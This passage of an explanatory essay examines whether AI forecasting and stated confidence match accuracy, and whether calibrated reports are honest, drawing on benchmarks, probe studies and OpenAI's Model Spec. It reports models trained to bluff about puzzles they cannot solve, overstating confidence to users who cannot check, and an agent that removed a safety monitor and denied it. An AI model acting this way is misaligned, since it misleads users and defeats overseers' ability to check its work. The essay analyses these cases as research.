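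ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar picture using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the gap at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year's progress, and projected parity in November.

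The ForecastBench comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical adjustment to compare them with current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring AI systems against a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

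It is hard to tell which improvements mattered. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. These steps should give it better information and reduce noise. At Metaculus in spring 2026, more reasoning effort raised the average score in all eight pairs of bots that shared a model. But bots that used one model with different search tools scored too closely to tell apart, and a bot with no search wasn't clearly worse than one using the news service AskNews. Bot makers disagreed about whether adjusting the final probabilities helped.

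Averaging forecasts helped only up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters can hurt accuracy more, by reducing information and increasing bias, than it helps by reducing noise.

These leaderboards report overall accuracy and don't split it into calibration and resolution. They show that AI systems can now assign probabilities to world events roughly as well as human experts, but not that the accuracy of their confidence in their own answers has improved by the same amount.

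### Where the comparison with people fails

A meteorologist can't affect whether it rains, but a language model that rates its own answer also produces that answer, so an intervention can change whether the answer is correct as well as the confidence reported. A reward for accurate confidence can therefore lead a model to produce wrong answers even when it could produce correct ones. Fixing the answer before the model reports its confidence, as ConfTuner does, makes the model's position more like the meteorologist's.

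Researchers usually have only the number a person states, but with an open model they can also use token probabilities and activations. A correction can therefore do more than Mandel's remapping could do for analysts, provided that the internal signal remains reliable on the new questions.

Researchers can also rerun a model on the same question, with no memory of its earlier attempts, and measure how much its reports vary, whereas Satopää and colleagues had to infer people's noise from forecasts of many different events. But reruns reveal only part of what they call noise. If an irrelevant detail in the question shifts the model's confidence the same way every time, the reports will agree even though they are wrong. Ten runs of one model also share weights and training, so averaging them cancels fewer errors than averaging ten people who have read different things.

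A deployed model has no direct equivalent of the weather forecasters' daily feedback, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. A wrong answer yesterday doesn't improve today's answers unless someone adds the result to the prompt, refits a correction or retrains the model. But during training, a model can receive thousands of graded answers in minutes, whereas the Good Judgment questions took an average of 102 days to close. The shortage of feedback that limits human forecasters mostly disappears for trivia and mathematics, where answer keys exist, but remains for questions about the future and other tasks where answers are hard to check.

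## When a calibrated report is an honest one

Bringing a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy may or may not make its reports more honest. A report can match how often the speaker is right without matching what the speaker thinks, and people sometimes state exactly what they think in order to mislead. A report can also be both badly calibrated and dishonest. For example, in a contest that rewards only the winner, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely may do best to say 100%.

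### Calibration, faithfulness and sincerity

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A report is faithful if it matches the speaker's own estimate. For a language model, that estimate is an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right. A speaker is sincere if they aren't trying to give the listener a false impression about the facts or their own estimate. Each property can occur without the other two.

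For half of the houses he inspects, a surveyor is 90% sure that the house is sound, and for the other half he is 50% sure. He tells every buyer that he is 70% sure, to hide which houses are doubtful so that nobody backs out. If his own estimates are accurate, 70% of the houses turn out to be sound, so his reports are calibrated even though none of them matches what he thinks.

A poker player with a reputation for bluffing says she is 90% sure she has the best hand. That is her real estimate, so the report is faithful. She says it because she expects her opponent to disbelieve her and call, so the report is insincere. It is also badly calibrated, because she is right only 60% of the time when she feels this sure.

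A student sincerely reports that each of her exam answers has about a 50% chance of being right. But she would bet £4 to win £1 on any of them, which makes sense only if she thinks the chance is at least 80%. Her answers are right 95% of the time. Her sincere report therefore matches neither her accuracy nor the estimate that guides her choices.

Measuring calibration requires many reports. We can judge whether a single report is faithful if something other than the report reveals the speaker's estimate. Sincerity depends on why the speaker made the report, so we can't judge it by comparing numbers.

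Sincerity is hard to define for a language model, but one workable test is whether a false report depends on its effect on the listener. If a model overstates its confidence only to users who can't check the answer, the overstatement functions as an attempt to mislead, whether or not the model has intentions. If it overstates its confidence to everyone, this may only be a general tendency.

### Measuring faithfulness

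Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response by the gap between how decisively it is worded and how confident the model is internally. For a response with one claim, the score amounts to:

faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|

Here d is the decisiveness of the wording and c is the model's internal confidence, for example the share of repeated answers that agree with the claim. Suppose a model names Glasgow without hedging (d = 1), but only six of ten repeated answers agree (c = 0.6). The score is 0.6. If the model had written "I think it was Glasgow", and readers took that to mean about 70% confidence (d = 0.7), the score would be 0.9.

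Nearly all the models in the 2024 study answered decisively even when they were internally quite uncertain. When prompted to express uncertainty, they hedged, but their hedges didn't match how uncertain they were internally.

An average of these scores can be misleadingly high for a model that never hedges. If such a model is fully consistent on 80 of 100 questions and only 40% consistent on the other 20, its average is 0.88. Weighting the two groups equally lowers that to 0.70.

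The formula doesn't refer to the right answer, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times and states it flatly gets a perfect score. The score also depends on which internal signal supplies c. In the mathematics example from Liang and colleagues, the repeated answers agreed, but the activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. An unhedged answer would therefore be faithful to the agreement between answers but not to the activations. Liang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to check it against, and "confidence" for the model's belief that its answer is right, which can be checked against an answer key. Anyone who reports that an intervention improved faithfulness has to say which internal signal they used.

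*MetaFaith* (2025) uses the same approach in a wider study of how model size, post-training, task difficulty and prompt wording affect faithfulness. It also tests existing calibration methods, which may not improve faithfulness. If a model agrees with itself 95% of the time on some type of question but is right only 60% of the time, lowering its stated confidence from 95% to 60% would make it calibrated but less faithful to its repeated answers.

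Training can also aim at faithfulness directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample a model's answers, add hedges to them, and fine-tune the model on the result. The hedges are meant to reflect how much the model's answers vary, without changing the answers themselves. Xi and colleagues instead trained on confidences from a probe fitted to an answer key. Training on the model's own variation should improve calibration only to the extent that its answers vary more when they are wrong.

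### The argument for intervention

The case that intervention makes a model more honest can be put in five steps:

1. The model has an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right.
2. Its words fail to convey that signal.
3. Intervention makes its words convey it.
4. Words that convey a speaker's own estimate are honest.
5. So intervention makes the model's reports more honest.

The best evidence that a signal exists comes from probes that predict errors on questions they weren't fitted to, and from the logic-puzzle models whose activations still separated the puzzles after training had taught them to bluff. The objection is that a model can carry information about something without having an estimate of it. A patient's blood contains information about whether they are ill, and a laboratory can extract it, but the patient may have no opinion, in which case saying "I feel fine"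 wouldn't be a lie even if the test showed illness.

One could argue that a signal counts as the model's own estimate if the model uses it. Kumaran cites earlier work in which steering along a direction derived from token probabilities changed how often a model declined to answer, so something related to the evidence for an answer seems to guide the model's behaviour. There is no comparable result for the direction that best predicts correctness, so the case for counting it as the model's own estimate is weaker.

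### Whose estimate does a probe read?

A probe combines a model's activations with weights that researchers fit using an answer key. Suppose two teams fit probes to the same activations, but one team grades the answers correctly and the other uses a key that marks popular misconceptions as right. When the model repeats one of those misconceptions, the first probe gives the answer a 20% chance of being right and the second gives it 80%. The activations are identical, so the two readings can't both be the model's own estimate.

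The probes probably wouldn't work equally well on new questions. If the activations already sort answers by truth, the correct key should give the better probe, and this would be evidence that the sorting existed before anyone fitted a probe. But that evidence supports only the ranking of answers, because the probabilities attached to the ranking come from the key. In the running example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model's activations might separate the two halves perfectly, and a researcher would still need graded answers to learn that confidence should be 90% on one half and 50% on the other. This fits the bluffing models, where further training left the old probe's ranking mostly intact but made its cutoff useless.

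Even the ranking may reflect only what an outside observer could infer, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' outside classifier slightly outperformed the model's activations on trivia. An observer can also be more accurate than the model itself. For example, a Llama model trained with ConfTuner judged the reliability of GPT-4o's answers more accurately than GPT-4o did.

A probe trained to predict how often the model's repeated answers agree, instead of whether they match an answer key, more plausibly reads the model's own state. But it will also give high confidence when the model consistently repeats a mistake. A probe trained on the answer key is often more useful for deciding whether to check an answer, although it doesn't measure what the model thinks.

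The difference matters less after training than under steering. A weather forecaster who has learned from feedback to say 75% where she used to say 90% now believes 75%, and that judgement is her own. Similarly, once researchers have trained a model by scoring its confidence, it no longer needs their probe to produce its reports. Under conditional steering, the correction comes from outside on every question, as if a colleague rewrote the forecaster's number each morning.

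But training may teach a model only which digits to write. Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's output probabilities had changed most at the confidence digit. If the model uses the number as an estimate, it should search or decline to answer more often when it states 40% than when it states 90%. Without such differences in behaviour, it is hard to justify calling the number the model's belief.

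### From the estimate to the words

Yona and colleagues observed decisive answers, and Miao and Ungar found nearly unrelated directions for confidence and success. Both are evidence that words fail to convey the signal, but the words may convey something else. Kumaran argues that stated confidence reflects readiness to stand behind an answer. On the ten-level scale, whether a model later gave or withheld an answer accounted for 11% to 48% of the variation in its ratings, after allowing for correctness, while correctness accounted for at most 5%. On this view, the model isn't misreporting its chance of being right, because its stated confidence is a report of something else.

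Users would still be misled. A driver who asks a mechanic how likely the brakes are to hold, and hears "I'd drive it", learns about the mechanic's willingness to take a risk. If the driver takes the remark as a probability, he is misled even though the mechanic meant what he said. The objection does change the remedy from correcting a faulty estimate to getting the model to answer the question the user asked.

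If an intervention makes a model's stated confidence convey its internal signal, changing the signal on one question should change the stated confidence on that question in the right direction. Flattening fails this test because the stated confidence is the same whatever the signal does. Conditional steering passes because a lower probe reading produces a lower stated confidence. A match between the signal and the stated confidence isn't enough, since they can agree by coincidence or because both are always 70%.

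A steered model is like a ventriloquist's dummy only if the signal used to steer it isn't the model's own. When a person who can't speak chooses words on a screen with their eyes, the message is still theirs because the screen conveys what they selected. A correctness probe, however, may convey a researcher's estimate about the model.

### Honest reports and honest speakers

The ordinary use of the word "honest" supports the fourth step. We call forecasters honest when they state the probability they believe, even if they turn out to be wrong.

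The poker player is a counterexample because she states her own estimate in order to deceive, and most people would hesitate to call that honest. An adviser can similarly mislead a client through selective reporting, by giving accurate confidence for nine safe claims and leaving out the doubtful tenth, even if every number given is faithful.

In these cases, we should distinguish an honest report from an honest speaker. If a drug forced a habitual liar to state his real estimates, listeners could rely on his reports, but he would not be an honest man, and they should not trust him once the drug wore off. Steering is similar because it affects the model's reports only while the operator applies it, and it leaves the model's other tendencies mostly unchanged. Training might change those tendencies, but a model trained to report its confidence accurately on trivia could still mislead users about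 its mistakes in a long programming task.

The argument supports only a narrower conclusion. If a signal guides the model's behaviour, and an intervention makes its stated confidence follow that signal on new questions, the model's reports become more faithful. They also become better calibrated if the confidence the signal implies matches how often the model is right. Neither change shows that the model has stopped trying to mislead, if it ever tried to.

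### Three test cases

A television forecaster believes there is a 75% chance of rain. Her station's statistician knows that it rains on 90% of the days when she says 75%, so the station broadcasts 90%. That number is calibrated, but it isn't her estimate. The broadcast is honest if the presenter calls 90% the station's forecast. Saying "Our forecaster is 90% sure" would be false unless the forecaster has seen the correction and accepted it.

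A language model usually expresses confidence in the first person. If an operator steers a model to write "I'm 67% sure", the sentence may falsely attribute the probe's estimate to the model. A label next to the answer reading "Estimated chance of being right: 67%" doesn't attribute the estimate to the model. Displaying the probe's number is therefore more honest than steering, and it also costs less.

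**A constant forecast.** Suppose a speaker is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer. If she can't tell which of her answers are more likely to be right, this is the most honest report she can give, although it helps the listener very little. If she can tell, she is withholding what she knows. The reliability diagram shows a single point on the diagonal in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate measure of how well she can tell. For a model, one could compare the AUROC of its stated confidence with that of an internal signal on the same answers.

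An intervention that improves ECE by flattening can thus make a model withhold a ranking that its activations still contain.

Suppose a model claims to have solved every puzzle because training rewarded that claim, even though its activations separate the puzzles it can solve from those it can't. Its report is unfaithful if that separation counts as the model's own estimate of whether it can solve a puzzle. The report may not be insincere, though, because a human bluffer intends to be believed, while the model may only have learned that one answer earns more reward than another.

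Telling the model that a perfect checker will examine all its claims, including the ones that used to escape checking, would help show whether it bluffs strategically or out of habit. If it stopped bluffing, that would suggest the bluffs were a strategy that depended on not getting caught. If it continued, habit would be the better explanation, although the model might also not believe the announcement.

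False statements about actions are easier to judge than false statements about confidence. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A record of what the agent did can show that such a denial is false. There is no comparable record of how sure a model was, so researchers have to use an internal signal instead, and it is open to doubt whose estimate that signal is.

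Lowering the bluffing model's stated confidence would help users, because an answer followed by "5% sure" no longer deceives anyone who reads that figure. But the reward that trained the model to bluff may still reinforce bluffs the probe wasn't built to detect, so changing the reward is the better fix where the developer can do it.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This requirement is closer to faithfulness than to calibration, because a model that always stated its average success rate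 could be perfectly calibrated without being truthful about which answers it was unsure of. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised its models to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. By default, the models were to use phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when asked. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

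Whether that ranking encourages faithful hedging depends on how far apart the outcomes are scored. Suppose a trainer assigned them scores of 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −2. If the model has a chance p of being right, a confident answer has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), a hedged one has 0.8p − (1 − p), and no answer has 0. The model then does best to decline below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 83%, and answer confidently above that. But a developer could follow the published ranking exactly and still train the model not to hedge, for example with scores of 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −1.1. Hedging is then never the best choice, because the model does better to answer confidently above about 52% and decline below it.

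In the 2025 guidance's examples, the grade also depended on whether the answer was right. One example used a hash (a fixed-length code that a program computes from a text) that many models have memorised. OpenAI counted the correct code as fully compliant if the model stated it plainly, but as a minor fault if the model began "If I remember correctly". That is reasonable if the model can tell what it has memorised, but a model that is only 80% sure would be marked down for accurately expressing its doubt whenever its answer was right.

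OpenAI has revised this part of the Spec more than once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Spec. A test that uses only a model's text can compare the model's hedges with the right answers, or with the model's other answers to the same question. Checking the hedges against the model's activations requires access that outside evaluators of closed models rarely have.

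Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should act and why. He thinks the difference has probably widened. For uncertainty reports, a rule of truthfulness applies most naturally to the report itself, which an evaluator can compare with an internal signal. An appeal to character also concerns the reasons behind the report, so it comes closer to requiring sincerity but is harder to test. Good character wouldn't be enough, however, because the student who sincerely reported 50% still gave her listeners the wrong number.

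### What to tell users about an adjustment

Nobody could list every influence on a model's stated confidence. Preference training, the system prompt and the rating scale the user asks for all change it, and most users would ignore a notice about each of them. Requiring disclosure of every adjustment would lead to an uninformative standard disclaimer.

OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb for uncertainty suggests a better threshold, under which an operator should disclose an adjustment when knowing about it would or should change what the user does. If steering moves a report from 85% to 83%, few people would act differently. The gap between 85% and 67% in the York example would give a user reason to check the answer, so the operator should disclose it.

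Three facts seem worth telling users in most cases:

- Who produced the number. A separate label can do this, whereas "I'm fairly sure" hides the probe behind the model's voice.
- What kind of question the operator fitted the correction to. A figure checked on trivia deserves less trust on a medical question.
- Whether the model's original report was very different, with that report available to anyone who asks.

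When training changes how a model reports confidence, a public description of the model is probably the right place to disclose it. The trained model produces only one report per answer, so there is no original to show beside it. The developer can still publish accuracy, calibration and discrimination before and after training, by type of question, and state whether the reward scored confidence against outcomes or against people's preferences.

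The purpose of an adjustment matters as much as its size. An operator who sets the steering strength to minimise the Brier score on graded answers is trying to inform users, while one who sets it to increase use of the product is trying to influence them, and may be insincere even if the model has no intentions. Users see the same kind of number in both cases, so operators should publish what they optimised.

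A confidence report can be dishonest even when it is meant to help users. Suppose users check too few answers, and an operator responds by having the model state 50% when the best estimate is 80%. More people may check, but the operator has misled them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides" what a person really wants risks paternalism, and the same concern applies to an operator who secretly shades confidence. The operator can instead have the model state 80% and recommend checking because a mistake would be serious. Users who disagree with the advice then still have an accurate estimate.
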